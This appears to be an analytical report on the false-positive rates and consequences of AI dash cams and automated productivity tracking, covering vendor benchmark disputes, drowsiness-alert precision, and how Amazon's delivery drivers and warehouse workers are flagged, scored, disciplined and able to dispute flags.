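Motive used the test in its advertising, and Samsara sued. According to FreightWaves' *Samsara awarded $30M over Motive’s marketing claims; Motive beats patent infringement case* (2026), a press release put Motive's success rate at 86% and Samsara's at 21%. Samsara said safety features were disabled on the test units. The VTTI report, last revised in October 2025, now says the researchers learned only after the study that Samsara's seatbelt alert was not properly enabled. Motive's *Fleet dash cam comparison* later listed overall rates of 81% for Motive, 26% for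 Samsara and 34% for Lytx.

In February 2026, an arbitrator awarded Samsara $30.3 million for false advertising and misuse of its platform, and Motive's chief executive told employees that the company had stopped using the study. Motive had claimed that its camera was three to four times more successful, accurate and speedy than Samsara's. A notice on its *AI Dashcam* product page now says that an arbitrator ruled these claims "literally false".

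The decision is sealed, so outsiders can't tell what the arbitrator found wrong with the claims. Ranking the vendors on these results would be unwise. Motive's misses are easier to believe, since Motive was the sponsor and had no reason to make its own camera look bad. That camera missed nearly half of the texting in the driver's lap.

VTTI tested a fourth vendor's camera, made by Nauto, in December 2024. According to Fleet Maintenance's *Nauto edges AI dash cam competitors in VTTI benchmark study* (2025), it alerted the driver every time, after 3.8 seconds on average. Work Truck's *Nauto Demonstrates Strong Performance in Distracted Driving Detection and Alert Timing* (2025) also reports that it detected smartphone distraction every time. Cameras may have improved a lot since early 2023, but a low alert threshold could produce the same perfect score, so we can't tell from the test how often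 the camera would flag drivers who weren't distracted on an ordinary shift.

### Alarms that people checked

Gao and colleagues provide the most useful evidence on false flags, because people reviewed what had set off the alarms. Cameras at a Chinese logistics company saved a six-second clip whenever the software detected frequent eye closure, yawning or similar behaviour. The researchers gathered 25,000 of these clips from 4,851 vehicles between April and July 2022. They labelled each one using the Karolinska Sleepiness Scale, which runs from 1 (extremely alert) to 9 (very sleepy and making a great effort to stay alert).

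Of the 2,744 clips used for testing, 2,065 showed a driver who was not drowsy, so precision was about 25%. Only 218 clips, or 8%, showed a driver at level 8 or 9, so for an employer that cared only about severe sleepiness, about eleven in twelve alarms would have been wrong.

Gao and colleagues do not explain how they chose the 25,000 clips. If the clips were not a random sample of the alarms, precision across the fleet could have been higher or lower than these figures. Sleepiness is also hard to judge from six seconds of video. And because the company saved clips only after an alarm, we can't tell from them how much drowsy driving the cameras missed. Still, the researchers describe the false alarm rate as high, and they had no obvious reason to exaggerate it.

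They then trained a second model to recheck the clips. It cleared 93% of the clips without drowsiness and kept 64% of those with it, which would raise the share of alarms that are correct from 25% to 74%. But a company that used it as a filter would lose more than a third of its correct alarms, including some for drivers close to falling asleep. The 74% also depends on the first camera having already removed most of the footage without drowsiness. If the second model had the same error rates on ordinary footage in which 1% of clips showed drowsiness, only about 8% of its flags would be correct.

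More recent work has reduced false alarms further. *Confidence-driven adaptive time window for real-time driver fatigue detection* describes software that adjusts how long it monitors a driver before deciding, based on its confidence. This cut false alarms by 35.2%. With the same cut in the Chinese fleet, precision would rise only from 25% to about 34%, assuming the cameras still caught all the same drowsy drivers.

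Results are usually better in laboratory tests. *A Real-Time Driver Drowsiness Detection System Using MediaPipe and Eye Aspect Ratio* (2025) is unusual in measuring both false alarms and missed drowsiness. Ten people sat at a computer with an ordinary webcam and alternated between blinking normally and acting drowsy. The software gave false alarms in 6% of instances, mostly when people covered part of their face or looked down, and missed drowsiness in about 3%. But the participants were not driving, and acted drowsiness is probably easier to detect than real drowsiness.

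A detector that does well on one set of recordings may do poorly on another. *A Review Paper of the Effects of Distinct Modalities and ML Techniques* (2025) describes a distraction detector that was 95.6% accurate on a set of images covering only ten categories of behaviour. It also describes research in which detectors did poorly on new recordings, even though the type of distraction and the camera angle were the same. *Real-Time In-Cabin Driver Behavior Recognition on Low-Cost Edge Hardware* (2025) suggests some reasons. In a real vehicle, the light changes quickly, hands and faces are often hidden, harmless actions can look like distraction, and the software has to run on a cheap chip.

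Drivers' opinions are a less reliable guide to false alerts than the footage. Teoh and Cicchino (2025), in *Subaru drivers’ experiences with the DriverFocus driver monitoring system*, surveyed 3,475 owners of private cars with a built-in camera. Among those who used it, 97% had received a distraction alert in the previous 30 days and 37% a drowsiness alert. Owners thought some alerts were false, and they may have been right, but a person who is nodding off can't judge this well. According to NHVR, many truck drivers doubted the technology until they saw footage of an alarm waking them from a microsleep.

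Vendors report much higher precision than Gao and colleagues found. Automotive Fleet reports that LightMetrics puts the precision of its drowsiness alerts at 94%, rising to 99.1% after more powerful cloud software rechecks them. The article equates 94% with about 60 false alarms for every 1,000 real incidents, but precision is the share of alerts that are correct, so the number should be about 64. Work Truck's *Lytx Fatigue Detection Technology Surges in Fleet Adoption, Achieves 90% Accuracy* (2025) gives Lytx's 90% figure for a system that includes professional review. If "accuracy" there means precision, about one alert in ten is wrong even after that review.

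The gap between 25% and 94% could reflect real progress, since Gao and colleagues' clips date from 2022, or different definitions of a correct alert. A vendor may count any alert triggered by a long eye closure as correct, while a researcher asks whether the driver was sleepy. Similarly, companies told the regulator, NHVR, that the devices alert in line with their settings, and that a driver or company may see a false positive where the vendor does not.

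### European standards for warning drivers

The European Union has required drowsiness warnings in all new vehicles since July 2024 and distraction warnings since July 2026. A manufacturer must show that a model meets the requirements before selling it, a process called type approval.

The drowsiness system must warn drivers who reach level 8 on the Karolinska scale. In the validation trials, it must detect more than 40% of such episodes on average. This requirement sets a minimum sensitivity but doesn't limit false alarms, so a system could pass and still have low precision. The distraction system must warn a driver whose gaze stays away from the road for about 3.5 seconds at speeds above 50 km/h, or six seconds at lower speeds. These limits determine when the system warns, and a driver can exceed them for a good reason.

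A sensitivity of 40% is reasonable for a warning system. The system wakes some drivers who would otherwise have had no help, and the rest are no worse off, provided they don't rely on it. The same sensitivity would be a poor basis for discipline, even with no false alarms. If two drivers each had one drowsy episode, there would be about a 48% chance that the system caught exactly one of them, and the company would then punish one driver and praise the other for the same conduct.

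EU law also keeps employers from using these built-in systems to discipline drivers. The systems must delete their data immediately after processing and may not make it available to third parties, which would include an employer. The vehicle's type approval is not evidence that a dash cam the company adds later is accurate, because the dash cam is separate equipment.

Buyers of fleet cameras have fewer standards to go by. *Driver Fatigue and Attention Monitoring*, by the British transport research organisation TRL, looked for standards and test methods that would help operators of heavy vehicles choose good systems. It notes that Euro NCAP, which publishes vehicle safety ratings, introduced basic driver-monitoring requirements for trucks in late 2024.

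### Different faces, different error rates

The cameras are likely to make more mistakes with some people than with others. Naturally narrow eyes can cause errors, and so can low contrast, such as a dark seatbelt across a dark shirt. IIHS, an insurer-funded US safety research institute, lists lighting, body position and differences in appearance among the causes of false positives. These differences include changes in the same person's appearance, so a driver could go months without problems and then start getting flags after buying new glasses.

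The tests do little to show how large these differences are. VTTI's only test driver was a white man with glasses, who wore a white shirt to make the dark seatbelt stand out. The researchers warn that results may differ for other drivers and clothing. Gao and colleagues had data from thousands of vehicles but don't report error rates by sex, skin tone or eye shape. The webcam test had ten participants, far too few to compare groups.

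A fleet could learn much about its cameras' accuracy from its own records. If human reviewers confirm half of the fleet's drowsiness flags but almost none of one driver's, the camera probably misreads that driver's face. The NHVR advises companies to set up the devices to fit all or most drivers, and to check before each trip that the device is set up properly for whoever is driving.

### An estimate of precision

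The precision formula from the previous section needs a sensitivity, a base rate and a false positive rate. VTTI's test supplies the sensitivities for one driver in dry weather. Base rates are harder to find. For close following, Camden and colleagues cite research on real driving in which truck drivers kept an average gap of 2 seconds, with a standard deviation of 0.62 seconds. If gaps follow a bell curve, about 5% are shorter than one second and about 21% are shorter than 1.5 seconds. Real gaps probably don't fit the curve exactly, and not every short gap would last long enough to trigger a flag. Still, the choice between Motive's threshold and Lytx's could change the base rate fourfold even if nobody drove differently.

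No public test seems to have measured the false positive rate for stop signs, phone use or close following on ordinary shifts. The table therefore assumes an optimistic rate of 0.5% and a pessimistic rate of 5%, and uses Motive's sensitivities from the VTTI test. The base rates for stop signs are also assumptions.

| Infraction | Sensitivity | Base rate | Precision at a 0.5% false positive rate | Precision at a 5% false positive rate |
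|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rolling through a stop sign | 77% | 1% | 61% | 13% |
| Rolling through a stop sign | 77% | 20% | 97% | 79% |
| Following closer than one second | 67% | 5% | 88% | 41% |

So the precision of a stop-sign flag could plausibly be anywhere from 13% to 97%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the false positive rate and the base rate. The table also covers only misperception, and the figures for close following would be even lower if it included flags for gaps that another driver caused.

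Drowsiness alarms are different because there are direct figures for precision, from 25% in the Chinese fleet to the 94% that LightMetrics reports. But neither figure would carry over to a fleet with a different rate of drowsiness. If drivers have one drowsy episode in every 20 hours on the road, a camera that catches all of them with 94% precision gives one false alarm in about 313 hours. In a well-rested fleet with one episode in every 800 hours, the same camera's precision would fall to about 28% if false alarms kept coming at the same rate.

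A vendor could publish the number of false alarms per 1,000 hours of ordinary driving for each kind of flag, along with the thresholds it used. An employer could then use its own base rate to estimate what share of its alerts would be correct, which it can't do from the percentage of correct alerts in another company's fleet.

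## What happens to delivery drivers after a camera flags them?

A camera flag in an Amazon delivery van can cost the driver a bonus and the driver's employer part of its payment from Amazon. In 2021, drivers had almost no way to dispute a flag. By 2026 they could dispute flags, in some cases from a phone app, but it is unclear how often they succeed.

Amazon contracts with thousands of small firms, which it calls delivery service partners, and these firms employ the drivers. Rosenblum (2026), in *Amazon Workers Step Into Orwell’s “1984” Every Time They Enter Delivery Vans*, puts the number of drivers in the United States at a quarter of a million. Netradyne supplies the cameras. Amazon decides which events count towards a score, and the delivery firm decides whether to pay the driver a bonus.

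### From a flag to a lost bonus

In 2021, Amazon rated each driver weekly from "fantastic" to "poor", based partly on camera events, and combined the ratings into a scorecard for each delivery company. Safety and compliance made up 40% of the company's score, according to an internal document that Vice obtained. The table shows how many events a company could have and still expect a "fantastic" rating.

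| Event | What counted | Limit for "fantastic" |
|---|---|---|
| Following distance | A gap of 0.6 seconds or less | 5 per 100 trips |
| Signs and signals | Passing a stop sign without a full stop, an illegal U-turn, or running a red light (which counted as ten stop-sign events) | 50 per 100 trips |
| Distraction | Looking down, looking at a phone, or talking on one | Fewer than 5 per 100 trips |

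Even a fairly accurate camera could use up these allowances with false flags. Suppose a trip is one driver's shift and includes 100 stop signs. If the camera wrongly flags 0.5% of lawful stops, the optimistic assumption in the previous section, it will produce 50 false events per 100 trips. The company would reach its limit even if no driver ran a stop sign. The following-distance rule is less strict than it looks, because many cut-ins leave more than 0.6 seconds, which is only about 8 metres at 30 mph. But one flagged cut-in per driver every 20 shifts would still reach the limit.

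A delivery company owner told Vice that Amazon paid companies rated "fantastic" an extra 15 cents per package, which would be $3,000 a week for a company delivering 20,000 packages. Some owners put pressure on their drivers in turn. After watching about a dozen videos of somebody without a seatbelt, one texted drivers that a single camera event of any kind would now cost them their bonus. The seatbelt violations may well have been real, but under a rule like this, drivers also lose the bonus when a flag is false. A blameless driver who averages one false flag every two weeks would lose it in about 39% of weeks.

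Amazon's spokeswoman told the Washington Examiner that drivers' base pay would never change because of the cameras.

Amazon has since raised the scores that companies need. *Change Change Change*, a page of advice for delivery companies, quotes a 2025 notice from Amazon that raised the threshold for "fantastic" from 61 to 70 out of 100, and for the higher "fantastic plus" tier from 76 to 85. Later that year, the weight of safety in the score rose from 42.4% to 44.8%. A company that wants the top tier can now lose only 15 points, down from 24, and signs and signals alone account for about ten points. *What Trump Delivered for Amazon* (Eidelson, 2026) reports testimony from Johnathon Ervin, who used to own a delivery company in California, that being rated "fantastic" rather than "fantastic plus" lowered his pay per package.

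The advice page also says that most delivery companies are good at managing their safety scores and that many struggle more with delivery quality. False flags therefore probably don't do serious harm to the typical company in a given week. They could still seriously harm a particular driver, since a company can have a good average while a few of its drivers get most of the flags.

Drivers can lose their jobs as well as a bonus. *Amazon driver breaks down the A.I. system watching workers for safety violations* (Royle, 2023) cites a report in The Information that too many violations could lead to dismissal. According to company records that Eidelson obtained, Amazon also ranks each delivery company's drivers for its owner and can deactivate a driver it isn't satisfied with. Amazon says the delivery company may keep such a driver employed in other work, but Ervin's company had no customer besides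 Amazon.

Neither article gives the number of drivers who lost work because of camera flags. One of Ervin's drivers testified that Amazon took him off the road because he hadn't completed a five-minute training video, and that he spent weeks without pay waiting to be reactivated. No camera was involved, but a driver whom Amazon deactivated over camera flags might face a similar wait.

### Which flags drivers complain about

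For its 2021 article, Vice spoke to six drivers in several states and to the owner of a delivery company in Washington state. A driver in Oklahoma thought false stop-sign violations were the biggest problem. Besides the yield signs and blind corners described earlier, interviewees complained about flags on dirt roads with no sign. Drivers also said the cameras flagged them for distraction when they checked a side mirror or adjusted the radio.

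Only some of these complaints describe false positives under Amazon's own definitions. Checking a mirror doesn't fit any of the three kinds of distraction in the internal document, so flagging a driver for it is a false positive. Adjusting the radio may involve looking down, which the document does count as distraction. The stop-sign rule covers anyone who drives past the sign without fully stopping, so a driver who first stops beyond the sign to see around a bush has broken the rule as written.

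The six interviews show that certain errors occur, and the similar stories from different states make it unlikely that one badly fitted camera caused them. The interviews can't show how often the cameras are wrong, because Amazon's delivery companies had about 115,000 drivers in the United States at the time, and drivers with a grievance are probably more willing to talk to a reporter. Amazon's spokeswoman told Threatpost that most drivers say they love the technology, which the interviews don't rule out.

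Similar complaints continued after 2021. The driver in Royle's article said the camera had mistaken a colleague scratching his beard for someone on the phone. Drivers told Eidelson in 2026 that cameras had flagged them for yawning, drinking water, and having breasts that hid the seatbelt. The seatbelt error would tend to recur for the same women, so they could collect far more false flags than their colleagues.

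### How drivers can dispute a flag

In 2021, only the delivery company could dispute a flag with Amazon, by submitting a ticket through a portal. Amazon told Vice that its employees manually reviewed every event that a company appealed. If the appeal succeeded, Amazon removed the event from the company's scorecard, according to the Washington Examiner.

Four drivers and the Washington owner nevertheless told Vice that appealing was impossible in most circumstances. The owner said there were too many events to review and Amazon was unlikely to overturn them. This could be true even if Amazon reviews every appeal it receives, because companies may have given up on filing them. The Oklahoma driver said managers wouldn't bother with a complaint unless the driver already had clear evidence. The best evidence would have been the video, which only the company could request.

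Netradyne added a feature called Driver Dispute in March 2024, according to Bulk Transporter's *Netradyne enhances GreenZone scoring system* (2024). Work Truck reports that drivers can use it to challenge an alert in Netradyne's app, and that the fleet's safety manager then gets a notification. The app's listing, Netradyne's *Driveri*, mentions "shared" videos of alerts, so a manager may have to release a clip before the driver can watch it.

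Amazon's drivers seem to have benefited. Jacobin's *Amazon Is Perfecting Total Surveillance of Its Workforce* (2026), by a former driver, says that video of an alleged infraction now goes to the driver as well as to Amazon and the delivery company. Amazon told Eidelson that drivers and delivery companies can both dispute anything they consider inaccurate. Top Priority Logistics' *Delivery Associate Metrics*, a delivery company's guide for its drivers, explains what to do about an unfair alert, such as a distraction alert for adjusting the air conditioning. The driver should open the app and appeal, and the alert "gets removed from your scorecard". (The guide also assures drivers that they will never need to appeal if they obey the law, which the air-conditioning example contradicts.)

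A driver in 2026 is therefore more likely to see the evidence than a driver in 2021 was. It is harder to tell whether disputes are decided fairly or in time, because neither Amazon's statement nor the guide names a deadline or the person who decides. Scores are weekly, so a driver who wins a dispute after the delivery company has paid that week's bonuses may get nothing. Removing an event from Amazon's scorecard also doesn't oblige the delivery company to pay a bonus it has already withheld.

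The split between the two companies makes it harder to hold either responsible. In a case about Ervin's drivers, US labour officials argued that Amazon controlled the drivers closely enough to be their joint employer. In April 2026, under a new general counsel, the officials proposed a settlement that did not treat Amazon as a joint employer. A judge approved it in May, and the drivers' union appealed.

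Other changes could make disputes more important. In June 2026, Netradyne launched AI agents that automate coaching and incident response, as FleetOwner's *Netradyne unveils AI platform to improve fleet safety and operations* (2026) reports. The product is for fleets in general, and Amazon's delivery companies may not use these functions. In a fleet that uses them, a driver could be coached for a false flag before anyone has watched the clip. Amazon is also introducing smart glasses that show drivers directions and delivery instructions. It says they will make deliveries safer because drivers won't have to look down at a phone. Jacobin's author agrees that this is probably true, but expects the glasses to extend monitoring to work outside the van.

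### Do the cameras prevent crashes?

Amazon said in 2021 that accidents had fallen by 48% since it installed the cameras. It also reported falls of 77% in stop-sign and signal violations, 75% in distracted driving, 60% in driving without a seatbelt, and 50% in what it called "following distance". By 2023, it was reporting a 35% reduction in collisions across the network. Netradyne's *Exclusively for Amazon DSPs* advertises a 23% reduction in accidents within 12 months among European fleets.

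If even a small part of these reductions is due to the cameras, they prevent serious harm to drivers and other people on the road, which is the strongest argument for having them. But Amazon and Netradyne give before-and-after figures without describing a comparison group, so the cameras' effect can't be separated from the effects of other changes. For example, Amazon's fleet was growing, and traffic in 2021 was very different from traffic in 2020. A fleet that buys cameras after an unusually bad year would also probably have fewer crashes the next year even without them.

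ExtremeTech's *AI Is Penalizing Amazon Delivery Drivers for Errors They Aren't Making* (2021) also points out that we don't know how Amazon counted violations before it had cameras. Amazon may have used the first weeks of monitoring as its baseline, since Vice reports that companies got four weeks of practice before events affected their scores. In that case, the 77% figure could partly reflect drivers learning what the camera would flag and avoiding it, whether or not this made them safer. The collision figures are more trustworthy in this respect because collisions can be counted without the camera.

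Amazon could have run a better test because it introduced the cameras to its delivery companies in groups, at different times. It could have compared collisions per mile at companies that already had the cameras with collisions per mile over the same months at companies still waiting for them. Changes in traffic or in Amazon's delivery targets would have affected both groups, so a difference between their trends would have been much better evidence that the cameras worked. The comparison would be stronger if Amazon had chosen the order at random.

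The best-known figure on the other side comes from ALIGN, a campaign group. It counted over 14,000 street-safety citations tied to Amazon-associated vehicles in New York City from 2021 to 2025, or about 2,800 a year, according to BKReader's *New Map Tracks Amazon Delivery Safety Violations*. We can't say whether this is a success or a failure either, because we don't know how far the vans drove or how many citations they would have received without cameras.

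### When footage helps the driver

Amazon's spokeswoman told Threatpost that the video also protects drivers, for instance when someone wrongly accuses them of a driving offence or attacks them. This is an advantage over older monitoring devices, since a sensor that records only hard braking can't show that a child ran into the road. Footage can also disprove a false flag. In the case of the beard, a few seconds of video should have been enough to show that the man had no phone. He disputed the violation, but Royle's article doesn't give the outcome.

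How much a driver benefits from the camera depends on which footage survives. According to Amazon's *Camera Technology Notice*, the device uploads video when it detects a possible safety incident and, in some vans, when the driver presses a button. Amazon or the delivery company can request other footage if it is still available, but the device continually overwrites what it hasn't uploaded. Suppose a motorist complains two weeks later that a van forced her off the road. If the camera detected nothing, the video that would clear the driver may be gone. Even in a van with a button, the driver would have had no reason to press it.

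Footage of a flagged event is more likely to survive because the flag triggers the upload. The notice describes continuous recording while the vehicle is on, so the seconds before the flag, which matter when another vehicle cuts in front of the driver, should also be on the device at first.

The notice also says Amazon and the delivery company may view the inside of the cab only if the driver started the recording, if they need to check whether an alert was accurate, or if the law otherwise permits it. This protects the driver's privacy but still lets them check a disputed distraction flag. A second version of Amazon's *Camera Technology Notice* doesn't include this restriction. Both versions let Amazon disclose footage to insurers, courts and opposing parties, so it could be used against a driver as well as to clear one.

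### Would coaching be enough?

Amazon told Vice that the technology helps drivers stay safe by alerting them in real time. These alerts don't need a score or a bonus to work. If they account for most of the safety benefit, Amazon could stop using flags to set pay without making drivers much less safe. The spokeswoman told Threatpost that safety matters more than a few unhappy drivers, but she assumed that the company has to choose between safety and keeping drivers happy.

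Whether a warning works probably depends on the behaviour. A driver who is drifting too close to the car ahead or falling asleep usually wants to know, so a warning may be enough. But drivers already know when their seatbelt is off. Some told Vice that they get in and out of the van dozens of times in a single neighbourhood and that buckling up each time slows them down. If the employer rewards speed, a spoken reminder may not change much unless the employer also gives drivers a reason to accept the delay, such as a bonus or a lighter route.

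One way to reduce the harm from false flags while keeping some incentive to drive safely is to warn drivers first. In the speeding system that Top Priority's guide describes, the van beeps, and the camera makes a permanent record only if the driver is still speeding a few seconds later. A careful driver who missed a change in the speed limit can slow down in time to avoid the record.

Amazon takes another approach with the independent truck companies that carry its freight, paying them up to four cents extra per collision-free mile, according to Netradyne's *Amazon Relay carriers*. To qualify, a company needs a dash cam that shares "limited collision data" with Amazon, and a disqualifying collision resets its mileage count to zero. The bonus depends on crashes, so a false distraction flag shouldn't reduce it. But crashes are rare and partly a matter of luck, so a careless company can keep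 earning the bonus for a long time.

Amazon could test whether van drivers need the financial pressure. It could keep the alerts and coaching everywhere but, at randomly chosen delivery companies, stop camera flags from affecting pay or discipline. Suppose the test included 10,000 vans, half in each group, and vans averaged 0.2 collisions a year under the usual penalties. The group with those penalties would have about 1,000 collisions in a year. If removing the penalties raised collisions by 10%, the other group would have about 1,100, and a gap that large would arise by chance only about one time in 40. In practice, the test would need more vans because crash rates differ between companies, but Amazon has far more than 10,000 drivers.

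### How drivers adapt to the cameras

Some drivers change how they drive to avoid being flagged. Several told Vice that they now stop twice at blind intersections, once before the sign, for the camera, and again where they can see the cross street. This may be safer than rolling forward, though a motorist behind the van might not expect the second stop. The change also distorts the data, because a driver who used to stop once, beyond the sign, and now stops twice will appear to have given up running stop signs. The driver in Royle's article said she has to pull over to sip coffee, which probably reduces distraction but takes time from a tight schedule.

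Others try to block the camera's view. A driver in Kentucky told Vice that most drivers at the company covered the lenses with stickers because the devices pinged all day and gave people undeserved bad scores. Managers didn't tell them to do this or ask about it. Some drivers wore sunglasses to avoid distraction flags. Sunglasses may not work against an infrared camera, but a pair that did hide the driver's eyes would also hide signs that the driver was falling asleep.

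Delivery companies have their own reasons to reduce monitoring. Vice reported earlier in 2021 that some encouraged drivers to switch off Mentor, a separate safety app, to meet Amazon's delivery targets. Covering cameras can also improve a company's score. If ten of a company's 30 drivers cover their cameras and Amazon still counts their trips, the recorded event rate falls by about a third even though nobody drives better, which makes the cameras look more effective than they are.

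Drivers who get many false flags have the most to gain from covering the camera with a sticker, but so do drivers who often break the rules. A driver who covers the camera loses alerts that might prevent a crash, and has no footage if someone else causes one.

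## How often do warehouse tracking systems write up workers wrongly?

No public data show what share of warehouse write-ups are wrong. Amazon's figures show that write-ups have been common, and workers describe many ways to get one without doing anything wrong. A barcode scanner's records are harder to check than a van camera's footage because they show only what the worker scanned, where and when. A gap between two scans looks the same whether the worker wandered off or the conveyor stopped.

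### From scans to scores

In a 2024 report, the US Senate HELP Committee, which handles labour matters, describes three measures that Amazon applies to warehouse workers with a computer at their station:

- Rate: how many tasks the worker completes per hour.
- Takt time: how long the worker takes over each task.
- Time off task, or "unknown idle time": how long the worker has been inactive at the station.

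Workers in Amazon's robotic warehouses told the committee that they had to shelve up to 350 items an hour or pick up to 450. That leaves about ten seconds to shelve each item or eight to pick it, so a six-minute gap can put a picker 45 items behind.

Amazon says it has no fixed quotas. The committee calls this a word game, because in 2020 Amazon described its "target performance expectations" to members of Congress. But the committee accepts that the targets vary, even for the same job in the same building. A worker who wants to check a write-up therefore needs to know which target applied that day. This is one reason states such as California and New York have passed quota laws.

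Cheon and Erickson (2025), in *Fulfillment of the Work Games*, interviewed 16 people from 16 Amazon warehouses in 12 US states, recruited through online forums. People with complaints may be overrepresented on those forums, and 16 interviews aren't enough to estimate an error rate. Interviewees said that a gap starts to attract attention after two to five minutes. One said that more than two hours of time off task meant instant dismissal.

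Amazon also counts workers' mistakes. Reuters' *Behind Amazon's 13,000 Disciplinary Notices at New York Warehouse* (2022) describes Gerald Bryson, who counted stock at a warehouse on Staten Island. In 2018, Amazon wrote him up for making 22 errors while counting thousands of items over three days. In one, he recorded 19 products in a bin that held 20. According to the notice, Amazon would fire him if he made errors like this six times within a year.

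Error counts are probably more reliable than idle time, because somebody can recount the bin. But a mismatch between the bin and the database doesn't show who caused it. The person counting may have missed an item, or an earlier worker may have scanned 20 items and shelved 19. Cheon and Erickson describe an app that lists everyone who has added or removed items at a location, so Amazon can often investigate a mismatch if somebody takes the time.

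### Five gaps in one shift

Suppose a picker spends ten hours at the scanner, not counting breaks, with a target of 300 items an hour. The software counts every gap of more than five minutes as time off task. In this invented shift there are five:

| Gap | What happened | Did the picker break a rule? |
|---|---|---|
| 14 minutes | The conveyor jams | No |
| 9 minutes | The picker walks to a distant toilet and back | No |
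| 7 minutes | A manager stops to talk about safety | No |
| 6 minutes | The scanner logs the picker out and misses several scans | No |
| 6 minutes | The picker chats with a friend | Yes |

The record shows 42 minutes off task, of which the picker spent six idling. Only one flag in five is correct.

The gaps also reduce the picker's rate. Someone who picks at exactly the target pace of five items a minute whenever the scanner is recording finishes the shift with 2,790 items, or 279 an hour, which is 93% of the target. Without the four innocent gaps, the picker would reach 99%. In one write-up that Reuters obtained, Amazon warned a New Jersey worker of possible dismissal because he reached only 94% of the target, after weeks of exceeding it.

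So the same jam can count against a worker twice, as idle time and as slowness, unless the software subtracts stoppages from the hours. The software doesn't always seem to do this. One of Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said conveyor breakdowns gave her more "misses", and another said even 15-minute breaks counted towards the rate, so workers had to make up the time.

A jam and a chat both produce a gap, so the gap alone can't show which is more likely. That depends on how common each one is. If innocent gaps are ten times as common as idling, about one flag in eleven is correct. A longer threshold would reduce the number of wrong flags but might not make the remaining ones more reliable. In the example, a ten-minute threshold would flag only the jam.

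Amazon could improve on this with data it already has. If twenty scanners on the same line stop recording scans in the same minute, the line has probably stopped. This check wouldn't help with the toilet visit or the manager's safety talk, since those affect one worker at a time.

Workers who want to idle can avoid the flags. One interviewee described asking a friend at the next station to scan an item every two or three minutes. Another said pickers open a menu on the screen before they go to the toilet, because the time then doesn't count. The system could therefore flag a new worker for a toilet visit and miss an extra break taken by an experienced worker who knows these tricks.

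### Which gaps managers excuse

A flag doesn't have to become a write-up. Cheon and Erickson's interviewees said managers ask what happened during a gap and can clear it from the record. Managers also enter codes for work the scanner can't record, such as restocking a station. One worker who trained new staff entered her own code because otherwise she would have appeared idle. The share of write-ups that are wrong is therefore probably lower than the share of gaps that have an innocent explanation.

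How much lower depends on the manager. One interviewee said that managers sometimes accepted an explanation and sometimes gave a verbal warning for a gap that wasn't the worker's fault. Another found that the system had recorded an hour of work as a break. She said she was lucky to be on good terms with management, and that the same mistake could cause problems for other people.

According to one interviewee, managers sometimes edit workers' hours to hide low productivity that would make the managers look bad. Even a complete log of corrections would therefore be hard to interpret, because some of the changes introduce errors.

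A mistaken suspicion can also lead to an accurate write-up for something else. Reuters describes how a manager confronted Roshawn Heslop, a Connecticut dock worker, in 2019 for leaving his post. Heslop said he had gone to get a tool. The manager doubted it, Heslop swore at him, and Amazon eventually disciplined Heslop for his language. That write-up would have stood even if he had gone for a tool.

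### Three hundred dismissals in Baltimore

Amazon's automated warnings became widely known through Lecher (2019), *Amazon letter shows company uses an automated system to monitor & terminate*, which described a letter from one of the company's lawyers. According to the letter, software tracked each worker's productivity and generated warnings and dismissals without input from supervisors. The lawyer wrote that Amazon had fired "hundreds" of people at a Baltimore warehouse for inefficiency between August 2017 and September 2018. A spokesperson put the number at roughly 300 full-time workers, according to a passage quoted in Slashdot's *Amazon's Algorithm Automatically Fires Inefficient Warehouse Workers*.

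The warehouse had about 2,500 full-time staff, so Amazon dismissed the equivalent of 12% of them in about a year. The risk for any one person was probably lower, because turnover meant that more than 2,500 people worked there over the period. Amazon told Business Insider that dismissals had fallen over the previous two years in Baltimore and across North America.

In response to the original article, Amazon said that supervisors could override the system. This is compatible with the letter, since software can generate a warning without a supervisor's input and a supervisor can still stop it. But overrides protect workers only if supervisors look into the reasons for the warnings. Knowing the number of overrides would help, although a low number could mean either that the software was usually right or that supervisors rarely checked.

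None of this shows how many of the 300 were wrongly dismissed. Some were presumably slow at the job, and an employer has a legitimate interest in replacing people who can't work at a reasonable pace.

### More write-ups than workers

Better figures on write-ups come from a case that US labour officials brought over Bryson's dismissal. An administrative judge found in April 2022 that Amazon had fired him illegally for protesting about safety. Amazon appealed, saying it had fired him for defaming a colleague. During the case, the company told the judge that handing over every disciplinary notice would be too burdensome, but it gave totals for three warehouses. The totals count "disciplines", which include warnings, suspensions and firings. The table compares these totals with the number of workers, using Reuters' figures.

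| Warehouse | Approximate staff | Disciplines, year to April 2020 | Disciplines per worker |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robbinsville, New Jersey | 4,200 | More than 15,000 | 3.6 |
| Staten Island, New York | 5,300 | More than 13,000 | 2.5 |
| North Haven, Connecticut | 4,800 | More than 5,000 | 1.0 |

The last column is approximate because the staff numbers for Robbinsville and North Haven are from December 2020. Still, the gap between the two warehouses seems more likely to come from differences in the work or in how strictly managers enforced the rules than from people in Robbinsville breaking the rules more than three times as often.

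Amazon told Reuters that less than a quarter of its feedback to workers concerns things to improve, and that most of that quarter is about attendance. Reuters couldn't verify this. If the 13,000 disciplines on Staten Island were a quarter of all feedback there, workers would have received about ten pieces each in a year, which is plausible. If most of those disciplines were about attendance, fewer than 6,500 would have been about speed, errors or conduct.

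Attendance systems also make mistakes. The New York Times interviewed nearly 200 current and former employees for its investigation of the same Staten Island warehouse, according to the AI Incident Database. In the version on the website of SHRM, an association for human resources professionals, the Times reported that the system handling personal leave during the pandemic jammed and sent workers a "blizzard" of notices that they had abandoned their jobs. Staff rushed to save those workers' jobs, and the investigation found that some firings in this period were inadvertent. These are the clearest known cases of false accusations from an automated warehouse system, though they did not involve scanners.

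The individual write-ups that Reuters saw are harder to classify. Amazon wrote up one worker for taking four minutes too long on a break, even though it allowed five minutes' grace for walking. If the grace period applied to that break, the write-up was a false positive under Amazon's own rule. Amazon wrote up another worker for four errors in a week in which he picked more than 15,800 items correctly. He may well have made all four, but that count is weak evidence of how careful he was, because a picker who averages two errors a week will make four or more in about one week in seven by chance.

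Bryson's write-ups show how a worker can fail one accurate measure by trying to meet another. After the warning about errors, he slowed down to count properly, and Amazon faulted him for counting 295 items an hour instead of 478. He sped up to 371, got two more write-ups in the same month, and then got others for errors. In January 2019 he was fast and accurate enough that Amazon praised him. An employer can reasonably want both speed and accuracy, but Amazon would have learned more by looking at the two numbers together than by issuing a separate notice for each.

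Amazon said the write-ups don't reflect its current policies. It also acknowledged that some managers disciplined workers they should have coached, so some notices were mistakes by the company's own standards even where the numbers were right.

### Averaging over a longer period

In June 2021, Amazon announced that it had begun averaging time off task over a longer period before talking to workers about it. Reuters notes that the company didn't say how it had extended the period.

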